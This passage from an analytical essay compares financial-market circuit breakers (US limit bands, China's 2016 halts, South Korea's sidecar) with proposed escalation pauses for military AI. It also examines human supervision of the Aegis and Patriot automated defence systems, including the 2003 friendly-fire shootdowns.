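The United States has two kinds of pause. The older kind dates from the crash of October 1987 and stops the whole market. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13 percent. At 20 percent the market closes for the day. After 3:25 p.m. only the 20 percent threshold applies. In May 2010 the thresholds were higher and the market never reached them, so apart from the five-second pause in Chicago futures, nothing stopped trading while some shares sold for a cent.

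Regulators responded by adding a pause for single shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down, which the SEC approved as a pilot in 2012 and made permanent in 2019. According to the LULD Operating Committee, through which the exchanges run the scheme, two data processors work out a reference price for each share, normally the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. They then set a band around it:

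Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

For most of the day, the percentage for shares above $3 is 5 for large companies and 10 for others. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state". If buyers take those offers or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five.

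Under these rules, Accenture could not have traded at one cent in 2010. With a reference price near $40, its lower limit would have been about $38.

Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states that year, of which 10,763, or about one in nine, led to a pause. That is an average of 43 pauses per trading day. The committee saw no need to change the bands, but its own members operate the system it was judging, and the number of pauses doesn't measure how many of them helped.

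Because the reference price follows the market, the bands respond to how fast a price moves and hardly at all to how far. If a large company's shares fall steadily by 1.5 percent a minute, the five-minute average stays only 4 to 5 percent above the latest price, so the shares remain just inside their band. After half an hour they have lost over a third of their value without a pause. The market-wide halts do depend on the total fall since the previous close, but only for the index as a whole.

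### August 2015: pausing the parts of a connected market

The largest early test came on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after falls abroad. *US Equity Market Structure*, a paper from the fund manager BlackRock (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), called it the first true opportunity to assess the reforms made after 2010. The market worked for most of the day, but not in the first hour.

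The trouble was mainly in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, other safeguards delayed the opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly half of the shares the funds held had not started trading at the open, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Firms could not tell what the funds were worth, and the funds' prices fell so fast that they triggered trading pauses in the funds too.

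Of the 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, a little over three each. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, as saying that some of these products traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets. A pause makes such a discount harder to remove. A firm that buys a discounted fund needs to sell the shares in the fund's basket, or sell the fund again later, and a pause in either can leave the firm with only one side of the trade completed.

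A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, although every share listed on Nasdaq had opened on time, so missing prices can't be the whole explanation. Still, the day exposed a weakness in pausing single shares, because the firms that kept prices sensible needed to trade several securities at once and the bands applied to each one separately.

### January 2016: four days in China

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 and suspended it after 7 January. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent.

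On the mechanism's first day in force, the index was down 5 percent soon after one o'clock. When trading resumed after the pause, the loss reached 7 percent in about six minutes. On 7 January the index fell 5 percent within a quarter of an hour of the opening, and after the pause the loss reached 7 percent in about two minutes. Investors had been able to trade for only about 15 minutes all day. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the national regulator, announced that it would drop the mechanism. Its spokesman said there had been a "magnet effect", in which investors sold early because they could see the threshold approaching.

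Investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. Shanghai's main index also lost about another 12 percent by the end of January, with no circuit breaker in place. But the circuit breaker's design gave nervous investors a good reason to sell quickly, because only two percentage points separated a short pause from a closed market, compared with 13 in the United States.

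### March 2020 and South Korea in 2026

The US market-wide halts had their hardest test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 fell past the 7 percent threshold on four days within two weeks, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index never fell as far as the 13 percent threshold.

Trading pauses have since had a more severe test in South Korea. The country's exchange halts trading for 20 minutes when the main share index, the KOSPI, stays at least 8 percent down for a minute. By 13 July 2026 it had done so 13 times, seven of them that year, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026). Another halt came on 6 November. It was the year's eleventh according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026), and the tenth according to the news agency Yonhap. The index was unusually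 prone to large swings because two chipmakers made up more than half of it.

| Date | Market | Threshold crossed | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | United States | 7% | 7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | United States | 7% | 9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | United States | 7% | 12.0% |
| 18 March 2020 | United States | 7% | 5.2% |
| 28 July 2026 | South Korea | 8% | 10.8% |
| 6 November 2026 | South Korea | 8% | 6.0% |

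On four of these six days the market closed below the threshold that had triggered the halt. These closes don't show that the halts failed, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them, and investors who have learned bad news should be free to pay less. On 6 November the index was down 8.5 percent when trading stopped. It dipped only slightly lower afterwards and recovered part of its loss by the close. IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* reported that the government also held an emergency meeting that day, so the recovery can't be credited to the halt alone.

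In 2021, a group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the American halts and concluded that they had calmed trading without doing harm. The group had a stake in that conclusion, which is a reason for some caution, but the American outcome was clearly better than China's.

South Korea also has a pause that applies only to programs, known as a sidecar. When futures on the KOSPI 200 index move 5 percent and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes while other investors carry on. This is the closest thing in markets to a rule that would stop automated weapons and leave soldiers free to fight. By 23 September the exchange had used it 49 times on the KOSPI in 2026, compared with 26 times in the whole of 2008, according to Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*

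The sidecar's results have been disappointing. Industry officials told Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, that shares had often kept falling until the full halt took effect. The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market* argues that orders pile up during the five-minute pause and flood the market afterwards, which may make prices swing more. It adds that the United States adopted the same device after 1987 and abolished it in 1999 because it had done little to slow falling markets.

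Im also points out that the trigger can't distinguish a real threat to the market from a brief gap between futures and share prices, or from the effect of one large program trade.

### Do traders rush to beat the pause?

The magnet effect arises because someone who has to sell today and expects a trading halt soon will sell now, even at a poor price. If enough people do this, they trigger the halt they were trying to avoid. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this effect in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In his theoretical model, the prospect of a halt makes traders act earlier than they otherwise would and can increase price swings. When he added a second market without a halt, some trading moved there.

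Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reached a similar result in a model of investors who trade to share risk. The circuit breaker lowered prices and made them more volatile, which made its threshold easier to reach. The chance of a halt also rose faster as the price neared the threshold.

The effect is harder to find in real trading, because panics speed up by themselves. When a price falls faster between 4 and 5 percent, the cause may be the threshold or the same bad news that caused the first 4 percent. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where each share's price could move only 7 percent a day. They found that prices sped up markedly as they approached the upper limit, but they found only weak signs of this near the lower one. Fear of being unable to sell can't be the main cause of the acceleration near the upper limit,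 since traders there are rushing to buy.

Henk Berkman and Onno Steenbeek (1998) made a better comparison, using Nikkei index futures, which traded both in Osaka, under strict price limits, and in Singapore, under looser ones. If the limits attracted prices, the Osaka price should have diverged from the Singapore price as it neared its limit. They found no evidence of this.

March 2020 adds a little evidence against a strong effect. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them almost immediately, which left hardly any time for a rush during the session. After the halt on 16 March, the index's loss peaked at about 12 percent, roughly a point short of the next threshold.

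The findings are consistent if the effect depends on what a trader loses by being shut out. An American investor who didn't trade before the first threshold was reached had to wait 15 minutes, while a Chinese investor who didn't trade before the second had to wait until the next day, with no idea what the price would be. The theory therefore seems a fair guide to the effects of badly spaced thresholds and long closures, but a poor reason to reject all pauses.

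### A circuit breaker for escalation

Brown, Gould and Hamilton make their proposal in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article that compared the 2010 crash with a flash war. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Similarly, an automated system built to win the immediate battle may calculate that escalation is its best move. If the other side's system does the same, a skirmish could grow into a war that neither government wanted.

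The proposal calls for an "escalation metric" that would combine measures such as the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts, and the variety of weapons in use. An international treaty would require every state to build a circuit breaker based on this metric into all its military AI systems. If the metric rose too fast, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action by autonomous weapons and by the software that advises commanders. Surveillance and reconnaissance would stay on so that commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do next.

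They acknowledge that an aggressor might achieve its aims while keeping its actions below the threshold. They reply that designers could make the index sensitive to subtler forms of aggression, and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. Defenders might still suffer short-term tactical defeats, but they think this is worth accepting to keep a skirmish from becoming a larger war.

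That reply is reasonable for an accidental clash between two patrols, where losing the skirmish matters little. It is much weaker if they are fighting over something one side badly wants, such as an island or a bridge.

A circuit breaker that responds to speed will miss slow aggression, just as the US price bands miss a share that falls 1.5 percent a minute. A second threshold based on the total change since a starting date would catch slow moves, but the parties would have to agree on that date, and in a long territorial dispute the date may be what they are fighting about.

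An aggressor could also trigger the pause on purpose. It might seize the bridge in ten minutes and then let the index rise past the threshold, so that the pause would delay the counterattack while its troops dug in. A market halt doesn't give this advantage to whoever acted last, because a trader who sold just before it has no shares to defend.

The allowance for a proportionate response would help the defender here, but someone has to decide which side is defending, and each side's software would probably label its own fire as a response.

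Choosing the level that triggers a pause would be difficult too, because the right level depends on ordinary conditions. South Korea's exchange opened an evening session on 14 September 2026. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut* reports that the two-minute pauses for single shares took effect 1,637 times in four hours, about four times as often as in that day's regular session. Prices overall had moved less than during the day, but so few people were trading that small orders could set off a pause.

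US exchanges plan to avoid this in their own overnight trading, which is expected to start in December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wider bands of 20 percent with no automatic pause, and lets the listing exchange decide whether to halt trading in a share for the rest of the night.

An escalation index would face the same problem on a quiet border, where three drones in an hour might be a large increase. Exchanges can adjust their thresholds using data from thousands of pauses a year, but governments would have very few real crises to learn from. They would have to rely on simulations, which Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest the Pentagon's AI office should run. Simulations could show whether an index rises early enough to be useful, but only for opponents who behave as the designers expect.

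### What an exchange can do and a treaty can't

Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge that a circuit breaker relies on central control and that combat has none. They hope a treaty could replace that control, and cite the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. However, an exchange uses several powers to control trading, and a treaty would have to supply each of them separately.

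First, an exchange can enforce a pause without traders' cooperation. Trades happen only when its computer matches orders, so trading stops when the computer stops matching them. In the United States, a pause takes agreement among more than a dozen competing exchanges, but this is little reason to expect similar agreement among rival states. The exchanges run the price bands under a plan that has the force of law, and the SEC can punish any that ignore it. An army would have to stop its own weapons while trusting the enemy to do the same.

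The prisoner's dilemma applies to this decision as well. A force gains in the short term by continuing to fire, whatever the enemy does. Brown, Gould and Hamilton use this incentive to explain why machines would escalate, and it also gives each government a reason to disable its circuit breaker in secret.

Military circuit breakers would be harder to verify than chemical disarmament. Inspectors can watch a chemical stockpile being destroyed, and a state needs time and a factory to replace it. A programmer could remove a circuit breaker after the inspectors had left, with no visible sign until it failed to work when needed.

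Second, the price on an exchange is known. All US trading venues take their price bands from the same two processors, so every trader faces the same limits at the same time. An escalation index would depend on numbers that armies try to hide. Suppose the threshold is 100 and each side calculates the index from its own sensors. One side gets 105 and pauses, while the other gets 95 and keeps attacking. Neither has cheated, but the side that paused will probably think the other has, and it may not pause next time.

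To restart trading in a single share after a pause, exchanges collect the waiting orders and fill as many as possible at one price, so that the backlog doesn't arrive in a rush. Even so, critics of the Korean sidecar worry about orders that accumulate while it suspends program trading.

A military pause with surveillance left on would create its own backlog. Both sides' systems would keep finding targets for 15 minutes, and by the end each side could have a long list of them and weapons ready to fire. Commanders need surveillance during a pause, but the treaty would also have to set rules for resuming fighting, such as a limit on the number of strikes in the first hour.

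An exchange can undo some of the harm from a crash by cancelling trades. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. A government can pay compensation for people its weapons killed by mistake, but it can't reverse their deaths, which often provoke the next strike.

A market can let prices fall 7 percent before it halts trading, because people can accept almost all the trades made on the way down. A military circuit breaker would need a threshold low enough to trigger before the first serious losses. Real escalation is hardest to tell from a routine incident at that stage, so the breaker would produce more false alarms.

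Many military losses are not deaths, though, and automation may increase the proportion that are not. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Losing a drone is more like making a bad trade than losing a crew is, because a government can accept the loss without retaliating. Leaders would have more time to halt a clash that involved only machines than one with people aboard.

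Scharre had already pointed out in Foreign Policy in 2018 that regulators manage flash crashes with circuit breakers, but that "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

### A rush to strike before the threshold

Military planners who knew the threshold for a pause would have a stronger reason than traders to act before it was reached. A mobile missile launcher may drive away during the pause, while shares can still be traded after 15 minutes, usually at a somewhat different price.

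Suppose a force has found 20 such launchers and wants to spend an hour checking which are decoys. If it strikes at once, it expects to miss four. If it waits and a pause begins during that hour, all 20 will escape. When the chance of a pause is 10 percent, waiting lets two launchers escape on average, so the force should wait. If the index climbs and the chance rises to 30 percent, the average rises to six, and the force should strike immediately. Its attack pushes the index higher, which gives the enemy the same reason to hurry.

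This is the magnet effect with higher stakes, and it would defeat the treaty's purpose by leaving less time for checking just as a crisis became dangerous. Markets offer only indirect evidence that this would happen in war. Even in Taiwan and China, nobody could cleanly separate the effect from ordinary momentum, and commanders have reasons for restraint that traders lack, including fear of the war itself.

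Keeping the threshold secret, or choosing it at random within a range, would make it harder to exploit. But then no state could verify that its opponent's breaker had worked properly, and verification is already the treaty's weakest point.

Gradual limits look better than a full pause. In a limit state, trading continues within a fixed price limit and nobody is shut out at once. A military version might lower the number of strikes allowed per hour as the index rose. Each reduction would take away only a few strikes, so a commander would gain less by acting just before it. Both sides would still have to comply.

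### Rules without a referee

States have managed some dangerous encounters without any authority above them. The best-known device is the hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. A hotline is too slow to prevent an exchange of fire that lasts seconds, but it could keep the first exchange from leading to a second if one side can explain that its system malfunctioned and the other believes it.

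A hotline also depends on the right person answering. When the Tokyo exchange telephoned Mizuho about its mistaken order in 2005, it reached the wrong employee. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. A hotline for automated systems would need regular test calls and officers on duty who understood those systems and had the authority to pause them.

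Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz made a more specific proposal in *AI and International Stability* (2021), for an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. They modelled it on the agreement that the US and Soviet navies made in 1972 after years of collisions and near misses at sea. That agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. It also provided for signals to announce manoeuvres and for regular meetings to review complaints.

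This worked tolerably well without a referee because each captain could see whether the other ship was obeying, and the same navies met again and again. A captain who broke the rules could expect the same treatment the following week. Ships also gave up very little by keeping their distance. An escalation pause has none of these advantages. It would rarely apply, neither side could see whether the other was obeying its most important provisions, and obeying it could mean losing a battle.

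An agreement for autonomous systems would have to be more exact than the naval one, because a program needs a specific distance and a rule about who turns away first, even though an officer knows roughly what keeping clear means. Two navies could test such rules together before relying on them, and could use recordings from both craft to settle many arguments afterwards. The hard part is that either side can change how its drones behave with a software update, so good conduct last month would be weaker evidence of future conduct than it is with a human crew.

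The agreement also does little to restrain a government that wants an incident. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right of passage. The agreement is most useful in peacetime and at the start of a crisis, when both governments want to avoid a fight and the danger comes from automated systems misclassifying each other's actions. A flash war would also most resemble a flash crash under those conditions.

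The remaining option is for each side to limit its own systems, as trading firms do when they set their own thresholds. This requires no treaty or inspection. A government has good reason to set such limits because it doesn't want its own software to start a war. It can also tell its opponents about some of the limits to reassure them.

Traders did harm in 2010 by pulling back at the same time, but it would be welcome if two opposing armed forces did so. The danger is that only one side has an automatic pause and the other learns what triggers it. An enemy could then use decoys to trigger the pause just before attacking, much as Sarao misled other traders with orders he never meant to fill.

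The limits should therefore apply to actions that would widen the conflict. Defence against incoming fire should keep running under limits built into the weapons. A state could let its batteries shoot down missiles automatically but require a senior officer to approve any strike across the border or on a kind of target it hadn't attacked before. If decoys caused a false alarm, waiting for approval might delay retaliation by an hour. Some mobile targets could escape during the delay, but the officer would have time to find out whether the attack was real.

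## Aegis and Patriot: automated engagement under human command

Armed forces have run automated defences under preset limits since the 1980s. The US Navy's Aegis system links a warship's radar to its weapons, and the US Army's Patriot protects troops and bases from missiles and aircraft. In their most automatic modes, both can select a target and fire without waiting for approval, but people decide beforehand when the systems may do so. Both have also shot down aircraft by mistake. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, on its captain's order, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

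### Rules written before the voyage

Aegis crews control automatic firing through "doctrine statements", if-then rules that the ship's computer applies to every track (an object the radar is following). *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) says a rule can specify a track's position, altitude, speed, course and identity, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. A rule can also depend on identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. To use invented numbers, a rule might cover anything within 20 miles that is flying towards the ship below 500 feet at over 600 miles an hour and hasn't answered the query.

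The captain also chooses how much to leave to the computer, and Scharre describes four settings. In manual, sailors carry out the whole engagement. In Semi-Auto the computer does some of the aiming, and in Auto SM it does more, but in both a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. Auto-Special fires at any track that meets the rule unless someone intervenes. A captain can set Auto-Special for cruise missiles and Auto SM for aircraft at the same time.

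Scharre watched a crew demonstrate the settings in a simulator at the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia. A manual shot took less than a minute, Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special fired within a few seconds.

The officers and senior sailors who work with Aegis start drafting the rules months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. When the ship reaches its patrol area, the crew runs the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether ordinary traffic would trigger them. Only the captain, or the officer on watch with the captain's written authorisation, may activate the rules with the weapons enabled. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no rules active, as long as they were tested and ready. He wanted automatic fire for attacks with so many threats at once that a watch of ten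 or twelve people would miss some.

| Aegis | Nearest counterpart in trading | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine statement | Settings of an execution algorithm | A trader fixes the quantity; the enemy determines how many tracks meet the rule |
| Conditions that exclude a track | Pre-trade limit | An order's size is a fact; a track's identity is an estimate |
| Captain's activation of the rules | Trader's release of a parent order | The captain may activate rules that never lead to a shot |
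| Fire-inhibit switch | Kill switch | The ship's weapons stay off until someone turns a key; a trading program runs until someone stops it |
| Destroying a missile in flight | Cancelling an open order | The crew has only seconds |

Auto-Special is closer to a high-frequency trading program than to an execution algorithm, because the captain can't specify how many missiles to fire. There is therefore no equivalent of a parent order to compare the launches with.

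Trading systems usually run until someone stops them, but Aegis cannot fire until an officer turns the key on the fire-inhibit switch. While the key is off, the switch cuts the electrical connection to the launchers, so no software fault can fire a missile. In the demonstration, an officer turned the key on for each shot and off right after, even in Auto-Special. This suits a ship that fires rarely. In a long attack the key would have to stay on, and the switch would then work much like a trading firm's kill switch.

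Montgomery, a US Navy commander, argues that such caution could lead to the loss of a ship. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second. If the radar first detects it 30 kilometres away, a manual shot that takes 50 seconds comes too late, but Auto-Special has time to fire. The Aegis operators she interviewed didn't trust the automatic mode, though. They didn't fully understand how the rules interacted, and they knew weather and coastlines can make a radar show objects that aren't there. Both concerns are reasonable, so the captain has to judge in advance whether an attack is likely enough to justify the risk of automatic fire.

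### Limits without a common unit

A trading firm can measure everything its programs do in money, so a single limit can cover many different stocks. Armed forces have no common unit for adding a destroyed drone to a destroyed airliner, so they set separate limits on where a weapon system may attack, how long it may operate, which types of target it may attack, and how many weapons it may fire.

These limits give an upper bound on the number of mistaken launches before anyone intervenes:

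mistaken launches ≤ the smallest of: missiles loaded, launches allowed, firing rate × time until someone stops it

Suppose a faulty battery has 30 missiles and fires six a minute, and its supervisors need three minutes to stop it. It could make 18 mistaken launches in that time. A cap of four launches would reduce that to four, but it would not limit the harm from each launch, which depends on the target.

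Unlike a boundary on the map, a time limit or a cap on launches, a limit on target type depends on the machine's own classification. If the machine mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the limit won't stop it from firing. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A battery that held its fire in such a corridor would spare even an aircraft it had mistaken for a missile, but an enemy who discovered the corridor could attack through it.

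### 24 March 2003: a Tornado taken for a missile

The Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On 24 March a British Tornado, flown by Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and Dave Williams, was descending towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, partly because its angle of descent was similar.

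IFF should have corrected this mistake, but the Tornado wasn't transmitting its code. The crew may have switched the equipment off over Iraq and forgotten to switch it on again, or it may have lost power. This battery couldn't have recognised the signal anyway, because nobody had loaded the codes it needed. Energy Daily reports that the Royal Air Force's inquiry also blamed the computer's generic criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. These criteria didn't account for the fact that the enemy in Iraq had no aircraft in the air to launch one.

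A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training commanded two enlisted soldiers. Their outdated equipment couldn't connect to the network that linked other radars, so she radioed the other units to ask whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars might have been in the wrong place. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. They fired and killed both men aboard the aircraft.

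As at Citigroup, a person's check helps only if it draws on separate information. Scharre counts the classification, IFF and the person in the loop as three independent systems that failed, but the crew's judgement was hardly independent because they had little information beyond the output of the first two. If three independent checks each fail once in 100 cases, all three fail together once in a million. With the IFF codes missing, the IFF check could not work at all. If the crew also nearly always accepts the computer's label, the risk goes back to about one in 100.

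### 2 April 2003: "ready" meant "fire"

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered Patriot crews to approve every shot at an anti-radiation missile. They also had crews keep the launchers on standby, so a battery could track a target but not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide.

On 2 April a battery on the road to Baghdad picked up a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. The track probably came from interference between Patriot radars, which the army had lined up along the highway instead of spreading them over an area as usual. At battalion headquarters, the officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the officer only wanted to prepare. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries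 were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready would fire.

Two missiles launched at once. Near the target's position on the radar, their onboard sensors switched on and detected a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. His aircraft was sending the correct IFF signal and appeared on the battery's radar as an aircraft, but this didn't protect him because the battery had aimed at something else and the missiles' own sensors guided them to him. He reported the missiles by radio and tried to evade them, but they killed him within seconds.

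An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't aborted the missiles after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, while Scharre writes that no one was found at fault. The order was dangerous because its effect depended on a setting he didn't have in mind, much as Knight's reused flag had different effects in its old and new software. A warning from the launchers that "ready will fire now" would have given him a last chance to notice the setting.

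### Two in 11, or two in 41,000

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two killed friendly aircrew, so 18 percent of the engagements were mistakes. The army called that rate unacceptable. Scharre's book gives 25 percent because it adds a third incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Patriot was the target in that incident, so it is weak evidence of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target.

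The same two shootdowns were few relative to the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions within reach of about 60 batteries, or 20,500 missions per shootdown. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation would be even lower.

Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. A pilot planning a flight wants to know how often Patriot shoots down a friendly aircraft. A crew that sees a missile on the screen needs to know how often such a warning is false. The two are connected:

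share of engagements that are mistakes = F × e ÷ (F × e + M)

Here F is the number of friendly flights, e is the chance of shooting down the aircraft on each flight, and M is the number of enemy missiles, assuming that the batteries engage them all. With 41,000 flights, a chance of one in 20,500 and nine missiles, the result is 2 ÷ 11, or about 18 percent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, with everything else unchanged, it would have been 2 ÷ 902, or about 0.2 percent. With only nine missiles, the share would have fallen to 1 percent only if Patriot had shot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 flights.

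This helps explain why trusting the computer was dangerous in Iraq, though it was reasonable in the war the army had prepared for. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. According to MIT Technology Review, the board also thought the United States had deployed too many batteries, and each extra battery gave friendly aircraft another radar to fly past.

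Two mistakes are too few to establish a rate. Hours of radar operation would also measure exposure better than flights for the second shootdown, which began with radar interference rather than an aircraft. Despite these mistakes, Patriot was effective against missiles. It intercepted at least eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them harmed coalition forces.

### What people prevented

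People didn't prevent either shootdown, but Scharre argues that they prevented many more because they could change how Patriot operated before the same error spread across the force. He compares this with a fully autonomous version that would keep attacking friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. Coalition aircraft were flying nearly 1,400 missions a day, so an uncorrected fault could have recurred many times.

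The argument is plausible, but most of the people who made the correction were not at the controls. The crew that hit the Tornado saw the target disappear and finished their shift believing they had destroyed a missile. Around sunrise, when the aircraft was missing, others worked out what had happened. Commanders then had time to change the procedures because Patriot fired only a few times in the whole campaign. In a mass attack, a battery could use up its missiles before anyone learned of the first mistake.

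The new procedures also helped less than they might have. Without the standby rule, the battery on 2 April would probably have fired at the false track immediately. The rule gave people time to check the track again, but the officer's order unintentionally ended that time.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request approval. The decision stopped the mistakes by effectively taking Patriot out of use, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

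### Why the crews trusted it

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the army's research into how its crews came to make these mistakes. He attributes much of the problem to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. He found that Patriot's organisational culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

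The army had reason to expect such errors. Its own tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. The engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to misidentify. Hawley warned about relying on that mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, 11 years before the invasion.

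Training made the problem worse. Army investigators criticised "rote drills" that taught crews to carry out procedures quickly but gave them little practice in judging doubtful cases. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles, and their ability to track everything else in the air had declined.

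Automation bias explains only part of each shootdown, though. The lieutenant questioned the Tornado's classification when she called the other units, but she lacked information that would have given her a reason to disbelieve the computer, such as the test results or the fact that no Iraqi aircraft were flying. On 2 April the officer accepted a false track, but he left the decision to the machine unintentionally, because he no longer knew which mode it was in. More scepticism alone would have helped little in either case. Telling people to trust machines less isn't a general remedy either, since Citigroup's trader had overridden accurate warnings.

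People also find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's research, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Knight's staff had a poor monitoring screen but most of an hour to act, while the Patriot crew had only seconds.

The army later taught crews how to question a classification and gave other officers a larger role in the decision to fire. During a 2006 test of new software, Hawley's team still found that mistaken engagements and the conditions that lead to them were "all-too-frequent". By 2017, Hawley thought that training was still too short and that soldiers changed jobs before they became expert. He had also concluded that people may be unable to supervise a complex automated system reliably. That is a serious objection to any plan that relies on a supervisor to catch rare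 mistakes within seconds.

### The Vincennes and the Aegis record

Scharre sees Aegis as evidence that people can do better. Its rules reflect the intentions of the captain who will use them, whereas Patriot's reflected those of designers who wrote them years earlier. When Galluch took command of his own Aegis ship, he had 18 years' experience and had served on three others. Hawley adds that Aegis crews use their system constantly in real traffic and learn from the results, while Patriot crews mostly watch quiet screens. Patriot commanders also had reason to avoid demanding exercises, because the army judged them by how many crews they had certified as ready.

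The Vincennes is a hard test of this view, because an experienced captain made the decision himself. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that served both civilian and military aircraft. The airliner flew towards the ship along its normal route and sent a civilian IFF code. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and warned it repeatedly by radio. When nobody answered, the captain gave the order to fire. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing while sailors were reporting that it was descending.

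Scharre treats this as the opposite of the Patriot failures because the crew had too much to follow during the gun battle, and more automation might have helped. A rule like the one above with invented numbers wouldn't have covered a climbing airliner that was sending a civilian code. But a captain convinced that a fighter was attacking could still have fired manually, and a rule that relied on the crew's identification of the track would have repeated their mistake. Automation would have been most useful as an independent check to warn the captain that the aircraft was climbing and matched a scheduled flight.

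The case shows that a captain's authority and experience are not enough. Scharre argues that the Navy learned from it, and wrote in 2018 that nothing similar had happened since. That record is weaker evidence than it appears, because Aegis ships spent most of those 30 years at peace with their automatic rules switched off, whereas Patriot's two mistakes came in a month of war under crowded skies. In December 2024, after months of Houthi missile and drone attacks on ships in the Red Sea, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18, whose two aviators survived. Aegis practice still looks better than Patriot's in 2003, but nobody has compared the two under similar conditions.

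### Directive 3000.09

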